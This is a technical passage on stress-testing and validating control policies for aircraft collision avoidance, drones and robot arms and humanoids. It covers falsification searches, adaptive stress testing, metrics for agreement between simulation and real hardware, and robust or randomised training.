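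The search tests modelling errors by varying the parameters θ within Θ. If a policy fails only when three parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, 299 random draws have a 74% chance of missing the failure. A search can find it in five runs if the score gets steadily worse as each parameter moves toward the worst end of its range. One nominal run and three runs that each change one parameter show which way to move each parameter, and a fifth run with all three at their worst ends finds the failure. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, the first four runs all pass and don't show which way to move the parameters.

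Real scores usually have bumps or flat areas, so testers use search methods that can handle them. Some methods keep a population of parameter sets and repeatedly recombine those on which the controller performs worst. Others fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next run.

A search over noisy results also tends to exaggerate the worst case. Suppose 1,000 parameter sets all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the tester runs 100 rollouts with each. The worst set will typically show five or six failures, although it is no worse than the others. This is the simulation optimisation bias in reverse, since the search selects for bad luck as well as bad parameters. The tester should therefore rerun the worst set with new random seeds and report only the new result.

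### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) credits the method to Lee and colleagues, who used it to find likely mid-air collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tester uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to act against the policy. At each time step, this agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, and the simulator advances and returns whether a failure has occurred.

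In a typical version, the agent's reward for each step is the disturbance's log-probability, and these rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the run came close to failing. Once the agent can cause failures reliably, it gets a higher reward for causing them with more likely disturbances.

Suppose a drone experiences ten independent gusts, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and crashes if they add up to more than 10. A falsification search might return one gust of just over 10 and nine of zero. The most likely failure, ten gusts of just over 1 each, is more than 10¹⁹ times as likely. An engineer could reasonably dismiss the first scenario, but the second needs only ordinary gusts blowing in the same direction.

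The probability of a crash is about 8 in 10,000. It covers every sequence of gusts that adds up to more than 10, so it differs from the likelihood of this one sequence. It depends heavily on the assumption that the gusts are independent. If one gust lasted through all ten steps, the drone would crash whenever the gust's strength exceeded 1, which happens 16% of the time.

This search changes only the disturbances. To test the model's assumptions as well, the tester can let the agent choose the physical parameters at the start of the run and then the disturbances at each step. This method requires a probability distribution over the parameters. Alternatively, the tester can repeat the whole search at several fixed parameter values.

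### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, the tester knows only that the runs tried were safe. The worst case may lie in a part of the range the search never reached. An optimiser can also settle at a point where every small change improves the controller's performance, even though performance is worse at a point elsewhere.

In the encounter between two descending aircraft, for example, a search that assumed the worst case was a pilot who ignored every advisory would have missed the near mid-air collision that occurred when the pilot responded slowly.

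Engineers who test hardware often assume that a system which passes the most critical test will pass all the easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this holds for self-driving cars only if the autopilot always chooses the most appropriate manoeuvre available, and that the assumption generally fails.

Test runs can prove that a controller is safe over a whole range of parameter values if the tester knows how quickly the score can change. Suppose the vertical separation changes by at most 100 m for each 1 m/s² change in the acceleration limit. With test points every 0.1 m/s², every untested value is within 0.05 m/s² of a tested one, so the separation there can be at most 5 m smaller. If every tested run exceeds the required separation by more than 5 m, the whole range is safe. With ten parameters, however, a grid this fine needs far too many runs. Policies that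 switch between advisories also often violate the assumed bound, because a tiny change in a parameter can change the advisory.

The tester can at least check whether the search can find failures. One way is to plant a fault, for example by weakening an actuator until a known combination of parameters causes a failure, and see whether the search finds that combination. Another is to restart the search from many random points and compare its results with random sampling over the same number of runs. If each restart has a 10% chance of leading to the failure, 20 restarts would all miss it 12% of the time. The tester usually doesn't know that chance, so the calculation can't guarantee that no failure exists when the search finds none.

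### Judging whether a failure is plausible

When a search finds a failure, the tester should first check that a fault in the simulator didn't cause it. Search algorithms are good at finding simulator flaws such as overly long time steps and gaps between simulated objects. Repeating the run with a shorter time step or in a second simulator exposes many of these errors.

The next step is to check whether the real system could experience the same conditions. Each parameter should lie within its plausible range, and the combination should be physically possible. A drone with a heavy parcel but no increase in its moment of inertia fails this check. Some searches include such rules in the score. Corso and colleagues mention a study of autonomous driving that penalised disturbances that broke certain constraints, so that the surrounding cars obeyed traffic laws.

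For random disturbances, the tester can compare the failure with ordinary runs. In the drone example, the squares of the ten gusts add up to 10 in an average run and about 10 in the most likely failure, so the gusts in that failure are no stronger than usual. For the single large gust, the total is about 100, which practically never occurs.

Rerunning the test with small changes to the failing conditions also helps. If the policy fails throughout the surrounding region, the failure would probably still occur even with small errors in the simulator. If the policy fails only at one exact combination of conditions, the failure may be too rare to matter, although several isolated failures can mean that the policy is erratic.

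Finally, the tester should check whether any policy could have succeeded. For example, no policy can recover an unstable system that starts beyond its recovery boundary. Such a failure still matters if those conditions occur in service, but a better policy won't prevent it.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on what the tester knows about the evaluation model. A tester with a linear model can usually calculate μ in seconds and then try the worst combination in a detailed simulator. With only a simulator, the tester has to search and sample.

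| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, phase and delay margins | A linear model of the loop | The largest safe change in gain, phase or delay alone | Several things change together, or an actuator reaches a limit |
| Structured singular value | A linear model and a list of where the errors enter | Bounds on the smallest combined error that causes instability | The list omits an error, the machine is strongly nonlinear, or complex perturbations stand in for real ones |
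| Simulation lemma | A limit on the error in the transition probabilities | A bound on the change in a policy's value | The task is long or the failure rare, so the bound is too loose to use |
| Worst-case policy evaluation | A finite model and a set of plausible transitions for each state | The policy's worst value over those sets | States share a parameter, so the result is too pessimistic, or the sets miss the true model |
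| Falsification or optimisation over parameters | A simulator and a score for how close each run came to failure | A failing case, or the worst one found | The tester treats a failed search as a proof, or the failure found is impossible in practice |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and a probability model of the disturbances | The likeliest failure found | The probability model is wrong, or many less likely failures together carry most of the risk |

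## Checking the simulated results against the real system

A simulator can match the real system under nominal conditions and still mispredict the effect of perturbations. Suppose a real cart weighs 2 kg and its motor pushes with 10 N, while the simulated cart weighs 4 kg and its motor pushes with 20 N. The two errors cancel, and both carts accelerate at 5 m/s². With 2 kg of cargo on board, the real cart accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and the simulated one at 3.3 m/s². Fitting a simulator to recordings of normal operation can easily produce such errors, because those recordings may determine only the ratio of force to mass.

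A perturbation test relies on the change in the performance metric, so the tester has to check that change on hardware. The error in the predicted change is

[ f_real(perturbed) − f_real(nominal) ] − [ f_sim(perturbed) − f_sim(nominal) ]

The real cart loses 2.5 m/s² and the simulated one loses 1.7 m/s², so the simulator underestimates the loss by about a third. A comparison at nominal conditions would have shown no error.

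### A matched experiment

In a matched experiment, the tester applies the same perturbation to the simulator and the real machine, keeps the policy frozen, and compares the results. This works best with perturbations of known size, such as a weighed payload, a software cap on motor commands, or a queue that delays each command by a fixed time. The tester starts each simulated trial from the recorded starting state of a hardware trial. Ideally, the same code scores both sets of trials, using only signals available from both the simulator and the machine. Alternating nominal and perturbed trials on the hardware prevents a draining battery or a warming motor from affecting one condition more than the other.

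No one can put a real object back in exactly the same place, and a small difference can change the outcome. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around each real one and averaged the results. They also used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, because one of their policies makes random choices.

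The number of hardware trials limits how precisely the simulator's predictions can be checked. With 30 real trials in each condition, success rates near one half, and enough simulated runs to make their noise negligible, the difference between the predicted and measured change in success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so an experiment of this size can detect only large errors in the simulator.

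*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found mistakes that large. The study tested three policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One task took place in a cluttered scene, and the other was to open a drawer while keeping its path clear. Half of the perturbed runs changed the appearance of the target object, and the other half moved the objects. The table gives the number of runs out of 30 in which the policy broke a safety rule, for example by knocking something over.

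| Task and policy | Simulated, nominal | Simulated, perturbed | Real, nominal | Real, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Clutter, π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Clutter, GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Drawer, π0 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.6 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 4 |

For π0.5, the simulated and real results agree closely under nominal conditions on both tasks. In simulation, the perturbations never increased the number of violations, but on the real arm they increased it sharply in five of the six rows. A tester with only the simulated results would have concluded that the perturbations were harmless.

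Some of the difference may come from the experiment itself. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator scored the real runs while software scored the simulated ones. An operator stricter than the software could explain a constant gap, but probably not a rise from 0 to 17 between two sets of runs that the operator scored the same way.

Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proposed a standard set of such experiments for robot arms. Their perturbations change the number and positions of objects, surface textures, lighting and the camera's position. They would compare recorded trajectories as well as success rates. This could reveal, for example, that an arm misses objects in simulation but drops them in reality, even if it fails equally often in both. They would also estimate the probability that the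 real success rate exceeds a required level, given the simulated one. That estimate needs data on how simulated and real success rates relate, but the matched hardware experiments were still only planned.

### Three measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, for N policies under the same condition. The mean absolute gap is

(1/N) Σ |Sᵢ − Rᵢ|

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line:

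r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[ Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² ]

where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, and about 0 if the simulated rates contain no linear information about the real ones.

Robotics researchers often measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, the violation is zero. The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of the largest violation involving each policy, so swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates adds little to the MMRV.

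The table shows two imaginary simulators.

| | Real | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Policy 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Policy 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Policy 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute gap | | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

Simulator A ranks the policies in the correct order, but policy 1 fails in 20% of real trials and only 5% of simulated ones. If the requirement allowed a failure rate of 10%, policy 1 would pass in simulation and fail in reality. Simulator B has a much smaller gap between simulated and real failure rates, but it ranks the wrong policy first.

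The signed average gap can be even more misleading. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, uses mean bias error, the average of Sᵢ − Rᵢ. For simulator B this is exactly zero, because its score is 0.10 too low for policy 1 and 0.10 too high for policy 2. Errors can also cancel across conditions. If a simulator overestimates performance by 10 points under extra payload and underestimates it by 10 points under delay, the signed errors average to zero, but engineers relying on the simulator may work on the wrong weakness.

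Real simulators can resemble simulator A. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation and compared three kinds of policy on two tasks. The simulated success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the real ones, and there were no ranking errors, but the simulator underestimated the real rates. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six, so a perfect ranking on one task is weak evidence by itself.

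Agreement on one metric also doesn't imply agreement on another. Peng and colleagues counted a run as a safe success if the policy completed the task without breaking a safety rule. Ranked by safe success rate, the three policies came in the same order in simulation and on the real arm in all four combinations of task and condition, with a correlation of 0.88. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was 0.09. Across all runs, violations occurred in 13% of simulated trials and 34% of real ones. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing a policy, but not for estimating how often that policy would break a safety rule.

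These measures are unreliable when there are few policies. *H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task and pools all 16 combinations of method and task, because rankings of only four methods are unstable. But if some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation can be high even if the simulator orders the methods at random within each task.

The ranking measured on the real system is also uncertain. *PolaRiS* (2025) uses 20 real trials per policy in each environment to establish the true order. If two policies have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the worse one will score higher in about one in five such comparisons. So some of the simulator's apparent ranking errors may be errors in the hardware result.

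### Whether simulators show the right weaknesses

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests directly whether simulators reproduce a policy's sensitivity to perturbations. The researchers ran five policies for a robot arm on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. They changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object the arm had to handle. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

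For each policy, they scaled its sensitivity to each kind of change:

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

Each policy's rates are scaled between its own best and worst across all the kinds of change, so its least harmful change scores 0 and its most harmful scores 1. The table gives the averages over the five policies. SIMPLER has no test with new objects, so its values are scaled over three kinds of change.

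| | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

On the real arm, new objects did the most harm to every policy. REALM reproduced this, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts did the most harm and new objects did fairly little. Engineers who relied on VLA-Arena would probably have focused on layouts.

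REALM also ranked the policies most accurately. Its simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The correlations varied widely between perturbations, so a simulator with a high average can still be useless for some of them. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instruction changed, but its ranking when the appearance changed had no correlation with the real one.

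The scaling removes the size of each effect. A policy whose success rate varies between 0.80 and 0.82 can have the same profile as one that varies between 0.20 and 0.90, so a tester also needs the unscaled changes. The real arm made only five attempts per policy, task and perturbation. Combining the tasks gives about 45 attempts for each success rate, with a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, so some of the smaller differences between simulators could be due to chance.

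The researchers then trained the policies a little further inside REALM. With 10 demonstrations per task, the average error in the scaled sensitivities fell from 0.11 to 0.04. With 20, the sensitivities agreed less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. The basic problem with using this method in a perturbation test is that extra training changes the policy, so if the robot runs the original version, the tester is comparing two different policies.

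### Testing in a second simulator

Hardware trials are slow, and a failing policy can break the machine. A faster, safer intermediate step is to test the policy in a second simulator that stands in for the real system, as Gazebo did for the four-wheel-steering robot.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to correct the simulator's joint commands until the simulated motion matched recordings of a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They then trained policies in the corrected simulator. To see how large an error the method could handle, they built three target simulators with increasingly inaccurate actuators. The damping and friction values are in the simulator's own units.

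| Change to the actuators | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added damping | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Added friction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Delay of each command (time steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Error in measured joint angles (rad) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Motor inertia, relative to nominal | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Policies trained in the uncorrected simulator performed much worse as the mismatch grew. In one comparison on the hard target, such a policy stayed up for 33% of a 20-second run on average. A policy trained with the correction, which the network had learned from five minutes of motion in the target, stayed up for the full run.

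The graded targets show how performance declines as the error grows, which a single test can't. But all five changes increase together, so the results don't show which one makes the robot fall. The targets also leave out combinations that might be worse. For example, damping tends to suppress the oscillations that a delay causes, so a long delay without the added damping might hurt performance more than the hard target does.

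A second simulator also gives the tester exact values that hardware can't provide. On hardware, Fey and colleagues had to estimate how the robot's feet met the ground at the start of each recording, and the network might have learned to compensate for errors in those estimates instead of errors in the actuators. When they supplied the true values in the simulated hard target, the network still reduced the error in joint position from 0.072 to 0.018 radians, so it had learned to compensate for actuator errors.

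The targets can't reveal errors that they share with the original simulator. All three use the nominal model of the robot's body and of its contact with the ground. In that contact model, raising the robot by just 2 mm roughly halves the force on its feet. If the contact model misrepresents real floors, a policy could pass in all three targets and still make the real robot stumble.

The target simulators also could not have reproduced a shutdown caused by motor overheating, because none of the five changes concerns temperature. On the real humanoid, a running policy trained without the correction triggered the motors' overheating protection after a few seconds at a commanded 3 m/s. High torques in simulation might have been a sign of this problem. The corrected policy ran at that speed, and at lower speeds it used 20% less torque than the uncorrected one.

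Using a different physics engine removes some shared errors, but not mistakes in data that both simulators use, such as a motor's data sheet. A failure in the second simulator also doesn't prove that the policy would fail on the real robot. The larger mismatches in *Contact-UAN* exceeded those seen on the hardware, so a policy that fell under them might still have walked on the robot.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

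Once the tester has some matched trials, they can correct a much larger set of simulated results. Suppose a policy succeeds in 0.90 of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further trials, run both in simulation and on hardware from the same starts, it succeeds in 0.88 of the simulated trials and 0.78 of the real ones. The simulator is too optimistic by 0.10 on the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is

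0.90 + (0.78 − 0.88) = 0.80

This estimate is slightly higher than the real success rate of 0.78 because the 50 paired starts were a little harder than average, at least in simulation. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as the paired and simulated-only trials are random samples from the same conditions.

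The correction doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Let Y be a real result and S its simulated counterpart, with n paired trials and N simulated-only ones. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N

compared with Var(Y)/n for the real trials alone. If N is large, pairing helps when Var(Y − S) is smaller than Var(Y). As with common random numbers, this depends on the covariance of the two results, which has to be more than half of Var(S). The simulator has to predict which individual trials succeed, and a correct overall success rate isn't enough.

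In the example, 44 of the 50 paired trials succeeded in simulation and 39 succeeded on hardware. The precision of the estimated difference in success rate depends on how many trials had different outcomes in simulation and on hardware.

| Paired trials with different outcomes | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.059 |
| 15 | 0.077 |

The estimate from the 50 real trials alone has a standard error of 0.059. If the simulated and real outcomes disagree in five trials, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 91 real trials. With nine disagreements, the simulations don't improve the estimate. With 15, about the number expected if the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, they make it worse.

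Badithela and colleagues applied this method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They repeatedly drew 60 objects for paired trials and added simulations with up to 2,100 other objects. The table compares the variance of the real scores with the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores.

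| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to pick up a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings are the reduction in hardware trials needed for an equally narrow 90% confidence interval. For the tomato policy, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. Based on the variances alone, the saving would be nearly half of the trials, but the actual saving was smaller, at least partly because the researchers used a conservative interval that stays valid for small samples.

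In the last row, π0 scored 0.98 on average, so the real results had little variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulated scores mostly added noise. This problem may be common in safety tests, where a good policy rarely fails. A tester can check for it by calculating the two variances from a small paired sample before building thousands of simulated scenes.

The simulated-only objects came from a different collection than the real ones. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the simulated-only objects, so the latter may have been harder. The corrected average is about 0.78, although the real average on the paired objects was 0.83. The confidence interval assumes that both sets come from the same population, so it doesn't account for this difference.

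A related method, control variates, gives the simulations more weight when they predict the real trials better. It gave narrower intervals in some of the researchers' tests on artificial data. But its intervals sometimes missed the true value more often than they should have, especially as the number of simulations grew.

A correction measured at nominal conditions doesn't apply to perturbed ones. In the clutter task, π0.5 had no violations at nominal conditions in simulation or on the real arm, so the nominal correction is zero. Adding it to the simulated result for the perturbed scenes predicts no violations, but violations occurred in 17 of 30 runs on the real arm. The tester therefore needs paired trials under the perturbations. Spreading 50 paired trials at random over the range of perturbations gives a corrected average for that range, but a corrected estimate for a single dangerous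 condition requires enough paired trials in that condition.

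## Changing a policy that proves too sensitive

When a policy fails under a perturbation, the engineers first need to know whether any policy could have done better. To find out, they can optimise a new policy for the perturbed model and run both policies in it. Let π₀ be the original policy, π_θ the policy optimised for the perturbed parameters θ, and f a metric where lower is better. The rise in the metric then has two parts:

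f(π₀; θ) − f(π₀; θ₀) = [ f(π₀; θ) − f(π_θ; θ) ] + [ f(π_θ; θ) − f(π₀; θ₀) ]

The first bracket is the loss that a better policy would avoid, and the second is the change in the task's difficulty. If the original policy fails and the new one succeeds, the original is fragile and worth changing. If even the best policy for the perturbed model fails, the task is impossible under that perturbation, and the engineers must change the hardware or the operating limits.

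Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example of a fragile policy. A system with state X, command U and random noise W follows

Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + Uₜ + Wₜ

The true value of a is 1.05, and the controller minimises the average of X² + 1000U². An engineer who estimates a as 1.01, an error of less than 4%, gets the optimal rule U = −0.0424X. On the real system, this rule multiplies X by about 1.008 at every step, so X grows without limit. The task itself is manageable, since the optimal rule for a = 1.05, roughly U = −0.106X, multiplies X by 0.944 and keeps it under control.

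Some collision avoidance tasks are impossible. In the Lincoln Laboratory planning model, the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, so an advisory in the last 5 seconds can't prevent a collision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) explain in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* that the optimised logic issues no alert in that period, because a useless alert would be penalised. No change to the logic would help in an encounter that begins with 4 seconds left.

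Their optimisation took less than a minute on one processor, so repeating it for each perturbed model takes little computing time. For a neural network, the comparison can take days. It is also less conclusive, since a new policy may fail only because its training went badly.

### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the parameter better | The value is fixed but poorly known | Experiments, which may confirm the bad value |
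| Add physical margin | No policy can cope | Weight, money and energy |
| Restrict the operating conditions | Failures occur in conditions that the operator can recognise | Lost use of the machine |
| Estimate the parameter online | The value changes between runs and shows itself early | An estimator that can fail |
| Plan with a broader model | The value varies or is uncertain | Some nominal performance |
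| Optimise for the worst case | Failure is unacceptable anywhere in the range | Caution everywhere, and more computation |

The unstable system dx/dt = 2x + u, starting at x = 0.4, shows how the first three compare. If the growth rate is 15% too high and the actuator 15% too weak, no policy can recover. An actuator about 8.3% stronger would fix this, as would keeping x below 0.369. Better measurements might also help, because recovery is possible when both errors are below 11.1%. But they might confirm that the actuator is 15% too weak. If the machines differ, the engineers would have to test each one and reject the weak ones.

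Online estimation works well for a parcel's mass, which affects every movement of a drone from take-off. An aircraft's acceleration limit may be impossible to estimate in time, because it shows only when the aircraft starts to climb. The designers could instead store a separate policy for each type of aircraft. Planning with a broader model requires neither an estimator nor separate policies, and it worked well for the logic planned with random pilot delays.

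### Robust dynamic programming

For a policy that is too sensitive to its model, *Policy Validation* suggests robust dynamic programming. The designer lists several plausible transition models Tᵢ, with rewards Rᵢ, and repeatedly applies the update

U(s) = maxₐ minᵢ [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

For each action, the update computes the value under the least favourable model, then selects the action with the highest such value. Worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy takes the same minimum over models, but without maximising over actions.

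Suppose the aircraft may be strong or weak, and the system can advise a climb now or wait. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory, and γ is 1. After an immediate advisory, the collision probability is 0.001 for a strong aircraft and 0.020 for a weak one. If the system waits, half of the encounters need an advisory later, so the average advisory penalty is 0.005, and the collision probability is 0.002 for a strong aircraft and 0.095 for a weak one.

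| Action | Strong aircraft | Weak aircraft | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a climb now | −0.011 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| Wait | −0.007 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

A policy planned for the strong aircraft waits, because waiting scores −0.007 and climbing scores −0.011. The robust policy advises a climb, because with the weak aircraft climbing scores −0.030 and waiting scores −0.100. Climbing is therefore worse than waiting by 0.004 per encounter if the aircraft is strong, and better by 0.070 if it is weak. A designer who optimised the average over a fleet would advise the climb only if more than 5.4% of the aircraft were weak.

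An impossible model on the list can make the robust policy worse. Suppose a third aircraft is so weak that it always collides. Its value is −1.01 with an advisory and −1 without one, because issuing an advisory carries a penalty of 0.01. These are the worst values for the two actions, so the robust policy issues no advisory, even though one would protect the other aircraft.

Some methods avoid this by minimising the largest gap, across the models, between the policy's performance and the best achievable under the same model. For the hopeless aircraft, the gap is at most 0.01, so that aircraft no longer determines which policy is chosen. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) describes this objective as a way to avoid the excessive caution that worst-case optimisation often produces. The gap is the first bracket in the diagnosis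 above, so an engineer who has already optimised a policy for each model can calculate it directly.

### Robust collision-avoidance logic

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used robust dynamic programming to plan collision-avoidance logic for vertical noise of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s² at once. In the same noise sweep as the ordinary logic, the robust logic had significantly fewer near collisions than TCAS but issued more alerts. Its performance also varied less with the noise than that of the logic planned for 8 ft/s² alone. Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold then halved the alert rate and still kept near collisions well below the TCAS level.

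They then used the encounter model built from radar data, with these results:

| Logic | Cost of an alert in planning | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 11,300 | 92.9% |
| Planned for one noise level | 0.01 | 875 | 93.2% |
| Robust | 0.01 | 295 | 96.3% |
| Robust | 0.10 | 2,900 | 83.1% |

With the same alert penalty, the robust logic had about a third as many near collisions as the best logic planned for a single noise level. Per million encounters, it issued alerts in about 31,000 more and prevented 580 more near collisions, or one for every 53 extra alerts. In the planning model, the penalty for a near collision is 100 times the penalty for an alert, so the extra alerts were worthwhile by that standard, ignoring the penalty for changing an advisory.

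Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that the version that penalizes alerts more heavily could reduce near collisions by an order of magnitude compared with TCAS. But in their own figures, the reduction is about fourfold, and the share of encounters with an alert is about 10 percentage points lower.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from planning for several models. The robust logic also alerted more often, and ordinary logic would too if the penalty for alerting were lower. A fair comparison would vary this penalty for both kinds of logic and compare their near-collision rates at the same alert rate. If the robust logic were still safer, its advantage would come from better-chosen alerts.

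### Domain randomisation and the width of the range

Domain randomisation usually optimises average performance. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as

max_π E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

where J is the expected return, ξ the simulator's parameters and p the distribution from which the engineers draw them. A failure counts only in proportion to its probability under p. In the aircraft example, if p makes 3% of aircraft weak, the best policy on average waits, and weak aircraft collide in 9.5% of these encounters.

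Averaging gives more protection when the cost function penalises failure very heavily. In the linear system of Fujinami and colleagues, an unstable loop has infinite cost, so a controller that fails on even one sampled system has infinite average cost. They describe domain randomisation as a middle ground between trusting the estimated model and optimising for the worst case. In simulations of a three-state system with 500 random seeds, randomisation and worst-case optimisation both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than a controller that trusted the estimate. With more data, randomisation improved faster than worst-case optimisation.

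They also proved that the performance loss from randomisation can shrink in proportion to 1/N after N experiments, which is the fastest rate any method can achieve. The range has to narrow as data accumulate, because their bound includes a term for the spread of the sampled parameters, and that term stays the same if the engineers keep the original range. The proof assumes the model has the right form, so it doesn't cover structural errors.

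In the one-state example, if the range for a extends to 1.10, the rule U = −kX needs k above 0.10, which the optimal rule for the true system already satisfies. If the range extends to 1.80, k must exceed 0.80, which makes the cost on the true system at least six times the optimum. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same trade-off in robots, where very broad ranges can make a policy conservative and less precise even on the nominal machine. It recommends identifying the important dynamics first and randomising only the remaining uncertainty.

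Widening a range may also bring no benefit. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising actuator gains did not improve success on the real robot.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) compared worst-case training with training on the average over several models, using nine simulated tasks. For each task they chose three perturbations for training, such as three pole lengths, and three others for testing. They trained every policy five times. Worst-case training beat ordinary training on all nine tasks, and average training beat it on eight. Standard domain randomisation did significantly worse than both methods on the two tasks where they tried it.

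The test favoured caution because the nominal model always used the smallest perturbation value and the test values were larger. Averaging might work better for a fleet with errors in both directions. Extra data did not explain the advantage, since ordinary training with three times as many episodes was no better and sometimes worse.

### Torque perturbations in a humanoid robot

Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters, can't cover a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. Changing a parameter has the same effect as adding some torque to the nominal robot. A heavier leg, for example, accelerates as the nominal leg would if an extra torque held it back. Randomising parameters therefore produces only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*,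 tried to overcome this by perturbing the torques at the joints.

They trained walking policies for a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, using three methods:

- Domain randomisation varied friction, mass, actuator properties and other parameters. Most of the multipliers ranged from 0.6 to 1.4.
- Random force injection added random forces during training and varied the motors' strength by up to 20%.
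- State-dependent perturbation used a small neural network with random weights to calculate an extra torque of up to 50 Nm at each joint from the robot's current state. The weights changed at the start of each episode, so the policy met a different pattern of errors each time.

All three methods also varied the delay by up to 10 milliseconds. The researchers then moved the policies to a second simulator and commanded them to walk forward at 0.8 m/s. In one test, they set joint damping and friction to the maximum of the randomisation range. In another, they added a spring with a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian to each joint to pull it back towards its initial position. No policy had trained with such springs. The table gives average speeds in m/s, with results for three training seeds of the randomised policy in the spring test.

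| Test condition | Domain randomisation | Random force injection | State-dependent perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Maximum damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Added joint stiffness | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With the springs, two of the three randomised policies fell and the third made no progress. The policies trained with random forces kept stepping but barely moved. Those trained with state-dependent torques kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed.

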